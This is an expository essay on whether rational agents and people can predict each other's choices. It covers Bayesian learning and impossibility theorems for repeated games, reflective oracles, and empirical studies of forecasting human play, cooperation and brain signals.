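If Column chooses moves by tossing a coin, Row soon sees both moves and settles on a forecast of 50 per cent for each. That forecast is correct too, because in this literature learning to predict means learning the probability of each move, not the result of each toss.

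Now suppose Column alternates between heads and tails. The first two rounds rule out both constant strategies, and Row forecasts 50 per cent in every later round. The pattern is easy to see, but Row can't learn it because Row gave it zero probability at the start, and Bayes's rule can't raise a probability of zero.

### The grain of truth

Row's beliefs contain a grain of truth if she assigns positive probability to the strategy Column actually uses. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that she will then learn to predict him, however small that probability is. Her forecasts approach the true odds for all future play, not just the next move. Column's strategy need not be stable or simple, and he may be learning about Row at the same time.

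A low starting probability for the true strategy slows Row down less than one might expect. Meulemans and colleagues cite a standard result that her total forecasting loss over all rounds is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over that probability. Reducing the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the bound.

Kalai and Lehrer also showed that if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and each plays a best reply to those beliefs, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't have to start in equilibrium, because they approach one by learning.

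Their example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player considers only strategies of one type. A player using such a strategy plans either to cooperate for ever or to defect from a fixed round on. In both cases, she also defects for ever once the other player has defected. If Row expects Column to start defecting in round 20, her best reply is to start in round 19, which is another strategy of the same type. Whatever probabilities the players start with, their best replies stay within the set they both consider possible, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Either they cooperate for ever or they both defect from some round on.

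Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit for tat to the set destroys this property. A player who might be facing tit for tat may want to return to cooperation after a defection, which no strategy in the original set does.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

Row's beliefs cannot cover every strategy Column might use, because for any forecasting method, some strategy always takes the action that the method rates as less likely, as the contrarian box does with its two lights. Against such a strategy, the method's probabilities are wrong by at least one half in every round. Row therefore needs Column's strategy to be among those her beliefs do cover.

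However, each player's learning tends to produce strategies of a kind that the other's beliefs leave out. In the three-strategy example, suppose both players hold beliefs like Row's. None of the three strategies is a best reply to such beliefs, because none of them uses what a player learns. One best reply for Row is to watch Column's first move and show the same side from then on. Column wins when the coins differ, so one best reply for him is to show the opposite of Row's first move from then on.

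Suppose both players show heads in the first round, and afterwards Row always shows heads and Column always shows tails. Column sees only heads, predicts heads correctly and wins every round after the first. Row has seen one head followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so she concludes that Column is tossing a coin. She therefore believes that heads and tails are equally good for her and has no reason to switch.

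Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategies to the players' beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because each addition can leave another strategy missing. If Column adds Row's actual strategy to the ones he considers, his beliefs change and so does his best reply, which Row may not have considered. If she adds that reply, her own best reply changes again. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set of this kind became known as the grain of truth problem.

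### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved in 1997 that the difficulty is general, and Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, gives a stronger version. Take any beliefs, and any set of strategies for each player that might represent what the other considers possible. For a large class of games, the two sets cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other, apart from occasional rounds that become a vanishing share of the total.
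- Consistency: each player's set contains a best reply, or something arbitrarily close to one, to that player's beliefs about the other.
- Diversity, which Nachbar labels CS for caution and symmetry: the sets do not leave out trivial variations on strategies they contain.

The diversity condition has two parts. If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it must also contain a non-random one that only picks actions the first plays with reasonable probability. And if one player's set contains a non-random strategy, then for any fixed rule that translates its actions, such as "show tails whenever that strategy shows heads, and heads whenever it shows tails", the other player's set must contain a strategy that matches the translation in almost all rounds. Someone who can imagine a strategy can easily imagine it with the actions relabelled. The set of all strategies that remember at most the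 last ten rounds and the set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out both satisfy the condition.

The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies.

1. Suppose the sets are learnable and diverse, and that Row's contains a non-random strategy s that is a best reply to her beliefs.
2. By diversity, Column's set contains a strategy that always shows the opposite of what s shows. Nachbar calls it the "evil twin" of s.
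3. By learnability, if Column plays the evil twin, Row learns to forecast it. She then expects to lose every round if she continues with s, although tossing a coin would win half of them.
4. So s was not a best reply after all, because a best reply has to remain one after every history that Row considers possible.

Using a randomising strategy doesn't restore consistency. If it were a best reply, every non-random strategy it mixes would also be a best reply, and by diversity Row's set contains one of those strategies.

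The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games, however much the players care about the future. If the players care little enough about the future, it covers every game in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. It does not cover the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because an impatient player's best reply is always to defect, so the player does not need to predict the opponent.

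Nachbar's result still allows players to predict each other. If their strategies form a Nash equilibrium and each player is certain of the other's strategy, the strategies are learnable and consistent, but not diverse. So players can learn to predict each other in these games only if their beliefs exclude a suitable set of strategies from the start, which is close to the coordination that learning was meant to explain.

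### Matching pennies with unknown payoffs

Nachbar's theorem is about what players believe, but *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives a negative result that holds whatever the players believe and however they learn.

Their example is matching pennies played once a day for treats. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other does. If every prize were one dollar, both could work out the equilibrium and would know that the other plays heads and tails with equal probability. With treats, each player's equilibrium odds depend on the other's tastes, so each has to learn them from the other's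 moves.

Suppose first that the players care only about the present round.

1. If A's forecast makes one side look better, she shows that side for certain. If B forecasts well, he sees this coming and shows the opposite side for certain. A's forecast of B was then wrong. The same happens with the roles reversed, so two good forecasters cannot both play definite moves.
2. At least one of them, say B, must therefore be randomising, and a rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value.
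3. Suppose the history so far leads B to forecast heads from A with probability 0.127. Writing u for the value B puts on each outcome, B is indifferent only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink Coke) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake).

4. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, and each leads B to a single forecast. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations exactly is zero.
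5. So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

The players' prediction errors are large. When the treats are worth nearly the same, a player shows heads only if they expect it to do at least about as well as tails. So whoever loses a round must have given a probability of roughly one half or more to a move that the other player was certain not to make.

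Foster and Young's definition of learning allows occasional bad predictions. Let p be the probability a player assigns to heads in a round, and q the probability that the opponent's strategy plays heads. The player learns to predict if the average of (p − q)² over all rounds so far tends to zero. This quantity is the avoidable part of the Brier score, so players aren't penalized for failing to foresee a coin toss. In the example, at least one player has an error of about 0.25 or more in every round, so the two averages cannot both tend to zero.

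The general theorem allows players to care about the future, which makes the proof much harder, because patient players might reward and punish each other in predictable ways without randomising. The theorem takes a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability, and adds a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. If both players learned to forecast well, neither could expect to do noticeably better than break even, since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss. But if A were nearly certain to show heads in some round, B could do noticeably better by winning that round and tossing a coin in all later ones. Both players would therefore have to randomise many rounds in a row, and as before, almost no payoffs make a player indifferent that often. So for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to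 predict the other and that play does not approach equilibrium.

Foster and Young extend a weaker form of the result to every finite game. If normally distributed errors perturb the payoffs, there is a positive probability that a player never learns to predict.

An observer who only needs to forecast how often each move is played may do perfectly well. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other's future moves will follow the frequencies of past ones, and plays a best reply. In ordinary matching pennies, each player then shows heads half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium. The observer can forecast this frequency, while the players mistake each other's definite moves for coin tosses.

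### Games in which learning can succeed

The evil twin in Nachbar's proof, a strategy that always mismatches Row's, does not have to be sensible for Column. It is sensible in matching pennies, where Column wins by showing the opposite of Row's coin. But in a coordination game both players gain by matching, so a Column player who learned to predict Row would abandon the evil twin.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that to reach equilibrium, players only have to learn the play that results when both choose best replies to their beliefs. Under this weaker requirement, the impossibility result for Bayesian learning still holds for impatient players in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but it does not apply to battle of the sexes or other coordination games.

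Norman proves that players can learn to predict each other in coordination games where they are in equilibrium exactly when their actions match. Each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a fixed number of past rounds and initially treats all such strategies as equally likely. If that number is high enough, there are nearly optimal strategies under which the players eventually match by chance and then continue to match, and each learns to predict that they will. The players need to know the limit on memory because, without one, strategies that have looked alike so far could still differ without bound in the future.

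Games that require randomising are still the hard case, as Foster and Young's theorem would suggest. Players can approach equilibrium in these games if they randomise whenever two actions look almost equally good. Norman mentions that a noisy version of fictitious play does this in matching pennies. But such players sometimes choose an action they believe is slightly worse, so they are not the perfect optimisers described in the impossibility theorems.

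### Reflective oracles

A large set of strategies that contains its own best replies seems to require programs that can predict programs like themselves, which the halting problem rules out. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this with the reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. This one takes a program, an input and a number p, and returns whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. That program may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about itself.

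The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. This last rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

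- If r is above one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle then has to answer no every time, so r would be zero.
- If r is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle then has to answer yes every time, so r would be one.
- If r is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and everything is consistent.

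The contrarian forces the oracle to answer at random, which is uninformative but not wrong. The oracle also cannot solve the halting problem, because its random answers leave out the information needed to do so.

Players can use the oracle to choose their moves. In matching pennies, Row uses her beliefs to calculate the expected values of heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. She then asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2 does so with probability above one half. If heads is better, the oracle returns yes and Row shows heads. If tails is better, it returns no and she shows tails. If the two are equally good, the oracle answers at random, and that answer determines her move. When both players know each other's strategies, the only consistent probabilities for their moves are those of the equilibrium.

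Leike and colleagues used this idea to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set consists of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to a reflective oracle. It includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs that give each strategy in the set some probability. Players who hold such beliefs therefore have a grain of truth about one another. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the set because the set is not diverse in his sense. A best reply in the set may rely on the oracle's random answers, and Leike and colleagues note that typically no program can compute a non-random best reply, even with the oracle.

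This is also consistent with Foster and Young, whose result is about games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range. Only countably many games have payoffs that a program can compute, so the probability of drawing one of them is zero.

In the main convergence theorem of the 2016 paper, the players do not know what game they are playing. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player from time to time picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. For any margin ε, the probability that a player is within ε of a best reply tends to one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, acknowledge that this left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem without a full proof, because Thompson samplers are not the Bayesian optimisers of the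 1993 theorem. They complete the proof by showing that in any known repeated game that a program can represent, Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, including in games where the equilibrium is mixed.

### Why the solution is not an algorithm

Both papers show that the oracle and the resulting strategies are limit-computable, meaning that some program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right value, though it need not indicate when a guess is close. For example, one can "solve" the halting problem in this sense by guessing that a program will run forever and changing the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess will change.

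Leike and colleagues compute their oracle in a similar way. They list all possible questions and search for provisional answers to the first one, then the first two, and so on, checking each time that the answers are consistent when every program runs for a limited number of steps. Sometimes the current answers can't be extended consistently, and the search has to go back and change earlier ones. Each answer changes only finitely many times, so it eventually becomes final, but a player who needs to move now can't tell whether the answer she is relying on will change.

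A weaker requirement would be an algorithm that approximates a quantity to any accuracy the user asks for and then stops. Wyeth and colleagues call such quantities estimable, and no reflective oracle is estimable. If a program could work out the oracle's odds to within a third, a second program could run it on a question about its own behavior and then do the opposite with certainty, leaving the oracle no consistent answer. So the theorems show that rational players can hold consistent beliefs about each other and give an ideal that practical methods might approximate, but they don't provide a procedure for making the forecasts.

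### Agents that forecast themselves

The players discussed so far predict others' actions but not their own. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including other agents, and treats its own strategy as something separate that it is free to choose. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, which have beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everyone else's, and updates both predictions as it observes its own actions.

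When an agent predicts its own actions together with those of other agents, its actions can be evidence about theirs. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns a 40 per cent probability to both players cooperating, 40 per cent to both defecting, and 10 per cent to each outcome in which only one cooperates. It then expects its partner to match its choice 80 per cent of the time. With the usual payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a match is above 5/7, so the agent cooperates. A standard agent with the same overall forecast would expect its partner to cooperate 50 per cent of the time regardless of its own choice, and would defect.

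Because the agents reason differently, they also settle into different equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are correlated with the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply given the actual correlations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria and, under further conditions, approach embedded equilibria.

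To supply the grain of truth, they construct an idealised predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, as an alternative to the reflective oracle. The predictor initially assigns higher probabilities to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe than two unrelated ones, because much of the first description can be reused for the second. The agent therefore expects some similarity between itself and others before observing anything. Whether real agents are as similar as this starting point suggests is an empirical question.

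### Moves that nobody makes

Game theorists call the moves that players actually make the "path of play". Learning from observation guarantees good forecasts only of moves on this path, not of what the opponent would have done after a different move.

Suppose Row believes there is a 90 per cent chance that Column will cooperate until she defects and then defect for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that he will always cooperate. She values each round at 90 per cent of the one before. With the usual payoffs, cooperating for ever is worth 30 to her and defecting from now on is worth an expected 17.6, so she cooperates. If Column actually always cooperates, Row's beliefs contain a grain of truth and her forecasts are right in every round. Because Column would cooperate under either strategy as long as she does, her probabilities stay at 90 and 10 per cent for ever, and she never learns that she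 could have earned 5 in every round by defecting, instead of 3.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows for this. As Nachbar explains, the players may have mistaken beliefs about what would happen off the path of play. The theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium has approximately the same path, and one can construct it by changing the strategies off the path to match the players' beliefs. In the example, two players who really would punish a defection could sustain mutual cooperation.

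Mistaken beliefs can do more harm when players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies. One always shows heads. The other, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails and so wins two rounds out of three. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its own pattern would mean earning nothing ever again, so neither tries it. Thompson sampling leads to equilibrium in such games because it makes players try alternatives.

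Trying out alternatives is not always enough, even when the partner shares the player's goal. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) consider Alice, who wants to learn to cooperate with Bob without knowing his strategy. Some partners punish a first mistake forever, and no learner can do well against all of them. They therefore assume that Bob is forgiving, meaning that if Alice commits to any one action from now on, her long-run average payoff will be the same whatever she did before.

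Even with this assumption, no learning algorithm always does as well as the best single action. The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Bob's strategy is tailored to Alice's algorithm.

- If her algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he responds to only one action by matching it, the one she was least likely to settle on.
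- If her algorithm never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He chooses at random for longer than that, and would match her for good if she stayed.

With ten actions, Alice averages at most about 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, although some action would have averaged 1. An algorithm that might do either still falls short of the best action by at least about 0.32. Yet a forecast that Bob is equally likely to choose any of the ten actions would be correct in nearly every round she plays. The only thing Alice doesn't know is what he would do if she chose another action or waited longer.

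Bob's strategy is contrived, but ordinary learners cause a milder version of the same problem. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has chosen the first action 100 times, she has to choose the second 101 times before he switches to it. After a trial of 50 rounds, she would conclude that the second action doesn't work. The longer they have played, the longer a fair trial has to be. The guarantees for several existing algorithms assume a limit on how long such trials need to be.

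The theorem also leaves open whether some computable algorithm can succeed with every computable forgiving partner, because against some algorithms that randomly decide whether to settle, Bob's strategy may be one that no program can carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. He might choose the simplest strategy that is a best reply to his beliefs about Alice, or reason only a limited number of levels deep. A level 0 player never adapts, a level 1 player adapts to partners who don't, and players at each higher level respond to those at lower levels.

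## How well people's choices can be predicted

The theorems about learning apply to players who calculate perfectly. People don't, so only experiments can show how predictable they are. Economists have fitted models to thousands of choices in games, psychologists have asked people to guess whether strangers will cooperate, and neuroscientists have tried to read choices from brain activity before people act. The results are hard to compare because some forecasts are about how a group will split between two options and others are about what one person will do.

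### Models of first-time play

People playing a game for the first time often don't play a Nash equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five models of how people play instead. The models draw on the ideas that people reason only a few steps ahead and that they make a mistake more often when it lowers their payoff less.

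The level-k model is based on the first idea. A level 0 player picks at random, a level 1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level 2 player makes the best reply to level 1. Players at different levels can make different choices, as in this game, where Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Down | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |

At level 1, Row expects Column to play left and right equally often. Up then has an average payoff of 4.5 and down 3.5, so she plays up. At level 2, she expects Column to be at level 1 and so to play right, which gives Column a higher payoff whatever Row does. She therefore plays down, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

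Quantal response covers the second idea. Instead of always making the best reply, Row plays up with probability

1/(1 + e^(−η(value of up − value of down))),

where a higher η means fewer mistakes. With η = 1, a level 1 player chooses up 73 per cent of the time. A level 2 player who expects Column to make mistakes at the same rate chooses down 79 per cent of the time. A third approach, the cognitive hierarchy model, has each player reply to a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one directly below.

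Wright and Leyton-Brown collected ten published datasets of people playing two-player games. They fitted five models to part of the data and tested them on the rest. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices in the test data, so the results don't show how often a model predicted a choice correctly. Quantal level-k, which combines quantal response with level-k reasoning, did best on the pooled data and was best or nearly best on each dataset. All five models did better than Nash equilibrium.

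The cognitive hierarchy model has a single parameter, the average number of steps people reason ahead. Its inventors had recommended a value of 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the data supported a value between 0.51 and 0.59. This estimate may understate how much people reason. The model has no other way to account for mistakes, so it may treat careless players as if they didn't reason at all.

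By 2016, the best model of one-shot play was a cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses. In such a hierarchy, every higher-level player's choice depends on what level-0 players do, who need not choose at random. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) considers level-0 players who ignore the opponent's reasoning but may still follow quite sophisticated rules.

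### How much of the predictable part a model captures

Comparing models shows which one predicts best, but not how much room remains for improvement. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan proposed a measure of this, called completeness, in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). It is

(error of a naive forecast − error of the model) / (error of a naive forecast − smallest achievable error).

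A model that does no better than the naive forecast scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable scores 1.

Suppose a person picks one of two options 60 per cent of the time, at random. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the best possible forecast gets 0.24. A model that scores 0.242 is 80 per cent complete, even though nobody can predict this person's choices correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. The paper's own example contrasts planets, whose movements follow almost exactly from features we can measure, with share prices, which vary a great deal even when we know their measurable features.

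The smallest achievable error depends on what the forecaster can observe. A model that predicts as well as possible from a game's payoffs is fully complete relative to those payoffs, but it may still miss a lot that someone who knew the player could predict. Researchers don't know the smallest error in advance, so they usually estimate it by training a flexible machine-learning model on a large dataset. A model can also score high on completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which is high if the model fits invented data badly.

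In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) applied completeness to 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Each of 4,673 participants played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback, for a total of 93,460 choices. The models forecast what share of people would choose a given action in games outside their training data. The forecasts of a neural network given only the payoffs served as the estimate of the best achievable.

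| Forecast | Typical error in the share | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every game | 30 points | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 points | 24% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 15 points | 82% |
| Level 2, with error rates that depend on the game | 10 points | 96% |
| Neural network | 9 points | 100% by definition |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error. On that measure, Nash equilibrium does worse than always forecasting 50 per cent, because it often forecasts that everyone will choose the same action. Its completeness of 24 per cent comes from a different measure, which is higher when forecasts rise and fall with the true shares. For the other models, the researchers averaged the two measures.

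The network's remaining error is close to the minimum possible, because only about 39 people played each game and chance alone would make the observed share differ from the true one by 6 or 7 percentage points. The network was also as accurate on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants.

To find out what the network had learned, Zhu and colleagues let the parameters of the older models vary from game to game. The main gain came from letting people's error rate vary. Participants followed the expected payoffs less closely when the payoffs were very unequal or when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find. They followed them more closely when a single equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. The study left out games where players must randomize in equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so it does not cover the games in which players most want to be unpredictable.

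### From the group to the individual

A forecast of how many people will choose an action does not distinguish between individual players. Suppose half the Row players in the level-k example are at level 1 and half at level 2, all with η = 1, so that 47 per cent of them play up overall. A predictor that knows only this figure can do no better than forecast down for everyone, which gives a hit rate of 53 per cent and an informedness of zero. If the predictor could also tell each player's level, its hit rate would be 76 per cent and its informedness 0.52, but its forecast of the total would be no better.

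The data from Zhu and colleagues also imply a limit on how well such forecasts can predict individual choices. The share of people choosing a given action typically differed from one half by 30 percentage points, so a predictor that knew the exact share in every game and always named the more popular action would have a hit rate of at most 80 per cent. Its informedness within any one game would be zero, because it would make the same prediction for everyone, even though its results pooled over all the games would look like impressive knowledge of people.

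### Patterns in a person's own choices

A machine can forecast a person's choices more easily when it has seen their earlier ones, because people find it hard to choose at random. In matching pennies, many players switch between heads and tails too often. If a player shows heads and tails equally often but switches 60 per cent of the time, a machine that always forecasts a switch is right 60 per cent of the time, which gives it an informedness of 0.2.

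Engineers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit such habits in the 1950s. Claude Shannon's version distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and had switched sides between them. For each situation, it stored whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. A more elaborate machine by Shannon's colleague David Hagelbarger won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 per cent. This is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but luck is very unlikely to explain the difference over so many rounds.

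*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) tested existing theories of how people misjudge randomness on sequences that people had made up to look random. The theories captured about 15 per cent of the variation that a machine-learning benchmark could predict.

The largest attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. For people whose data were not used in training, Centaur generally predicted choices better than models designed for a single task did. Like Wright and Leyton-Brown, its developers scored it mainly by the probability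 it gave to the choices people actually made. The tasks differ in how many options they offer, so no single hit rate or chance level applies to all of them.

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns what its accuracy means. *Not Even Wrong* calls Centaur a path towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that reproducing people's answers doesn't show that a model produces them the way people do. These objections don't matter much to someone who only wants a forecast in a familiar task, but they do matter if the task changes, because a model that has learned the wrong mechanism may predict poorly in the new one.

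Centaur does well on the standard test, in which it reads what a person has done so far in an experiment and predicts their next choice. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur plays through a whole experiment by itself, as a simulated participant, its behaviour differs systematically from people's. Some of its accuracy on the next choice may therefore come from continuing patterns in the person's earlier choices, which a predictor in a one-shot game doesn't have.

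### Forecasting whether a stranger will cooperate

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people who have talked with each other can predict who will cooperate. Students talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then chose privately whether to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, and predicted what the others would do.

The students cooperated in 73.7 per cent of cases. Forecasts of cooperation were right 80.7 per cent of the time and forecasts of defection 56.8 per cent. These figures imply that about 81 per cent of the forecasts were for cooperation, and that the students recognised 89 per cent of the cooperators and 40 per cent of the defectors, which gives an informedness of 0.29. Overall, 76 per cent of their forecasts were right, less than three percentage points better than forecasting cooperation for everybody.

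Later researchers disagreed about whether this result could be replicated. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three new studies with the same basic method and combined them with all the earlier replications they knew of. The combined data confirmed that people can predict each other's choices after a brief meeting, even when the other person has a reason to deceive them.

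In all of these studies, participants knew during the conversation that a game would follow. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, students talked in groups of three without knowing this. Afterwards, they could not reliably tell who would defect, and people who watched recordings of the conversations did little better. One explanation is that players who know about the game reveal clues about their choices while they are thinking about it. If they are also allowed to discuss the game, the other players are partly judging whether a promise is honest, which is a different task from recognising a cooperative person.

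Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) had people in a laboratory watch a television game show that ended in a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money, and state the probability that each contestant would cooperate. On average, the stated probability was 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. A predictor that forecast cooperation at random with these probabilities would have an informedness of 0.07. The viewers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who had volunteered a promise.

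Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, separated some of these clues. They filmed 94 students for a few seconds before each choice in a repeated game. Each player got $5 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator got $10. Defecting therefore never paid less than cooperating but did not always pay more. 422 people recruited online forecast every student's first choice. Some saw the video, others a still photograph, others only the student's gender, and others only an identification number.

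Knowing a student's gender improved the forecasts, but also seeing the student's face did not improve them further, and the videos were no more useful than the photographs. In the first round, 27 of 44 men (61.4 per cent) and 43 of 50 women (86.0 per cent) cooperated. A predictor that forecast cooperation for every woman and defection for every man would have identified 61 per cent of the cooperators and 71 per cent of the defectors, for an informedness of 0.32. Its hit rate would have been only 64 per cent, because most of the men cooperated too. Forecasting cooperation for everyone would have been right 74.5 per cent of the time.

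The human forecasters were too pessimistic about the first round, expecting 58.7 per cent of the students to cooperate, far below the true figure. They became more accurate in the second round, after Schniter and Shields had told them what each student and partner had done in the first. Cooperation fell to 53.2 per cent in the second round, while the forecasters expected 58.8 per cent. Their overall forecast had barely changed, so they improved by judging better which students would cooperate.

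Other research on faces is also mixed. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (2024), Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano conclude that still photographs are of limited use. Slepian and Ames (2016), however, found that judgements of faces predicted trustworthy behaviour across 900 observations. They suggest that people learn how trustworthy others expect them to be, based on their looks, and then tend to act accordingly. If so, other people's forecasts help to cause the behaviour, as in the self-fulfilling bank run.

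### Brain activity before a choice

A predictor with access to the target's brain might not need clues from behaviour. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked 14 people to press a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt like it, while a scanner recorded blood flow in their brains. The participants watched a changing display of letters and reported which letter was showing when they became aware of their decision. The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish scans taken before left presses from scans taken before right presses, then tested it on scans that had not been used in training.

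The program correctly predicted which hand people would move 55 to 60 per cent of the time, according to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If it was equally accurate for both hands, a hit rate of 60 per cent means an informedness of 0.2. The earliest useful signal came from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, up to 7 seconds before people reported being aware of a decision and up to 8 seconds before they moved. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* describes a later study that used a more powerful scanner to examine this region's activity every 1.5 seconds.

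A person's previous presses may predict the next one about as well as the scans do. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) repeated the task, trained a program only on the sequence of earlier presses, and found an accuracy similar to that reported for brain activity. As in matching pennies, if a person switches hands 60 per cent of the time, always guessing a switch will be right 60 per cent of the time. The scans may even have picked up a trace of the previous press, because blood flow changes slowly.

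People's general preferences can also inflate the hit rate. In *Choice-induced inter-trial inhibition is modulated by idiosyncratic choice-consistency*, 32 participants chose repeatedly between two targets. Even when both gave the same reward, they chose their favourite 71 per cent of the time. A predictor that always picked each person's favourite would have a higher hit rate than Soon's program, although its informedness for any one person would be zero. Soon and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting people who used both buttons about equally often, but the order of their presses could still follow a pattern.

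Electrodes inside the skull give clearer signals closer to the time of the act. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded single neurons in such patients and could detect an approaching decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the patients said they were aware of it. This predicted when a patient would decide to move, whereas predicting a two-way choice requires knowing which option the person will take.

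Uri Maoz and colleagues (2012) studied something closer to a strategic choice. Their patients played matching pennies against an opponent by raising the left or right hand at a signal. In two patients, a real-time system correctly predicted the hand 68 per cent of the time, half a second before the signal. An improved version reached 83 per cent on recordings from seven patients, and 92 per cent when it could skip the 30 per cent of trials in which it was least confident. But many patients had probably already chosen a hand half a second before the signal. Detecting a choice already made is easier than the task of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has to forecast a choice that someone is still considering.

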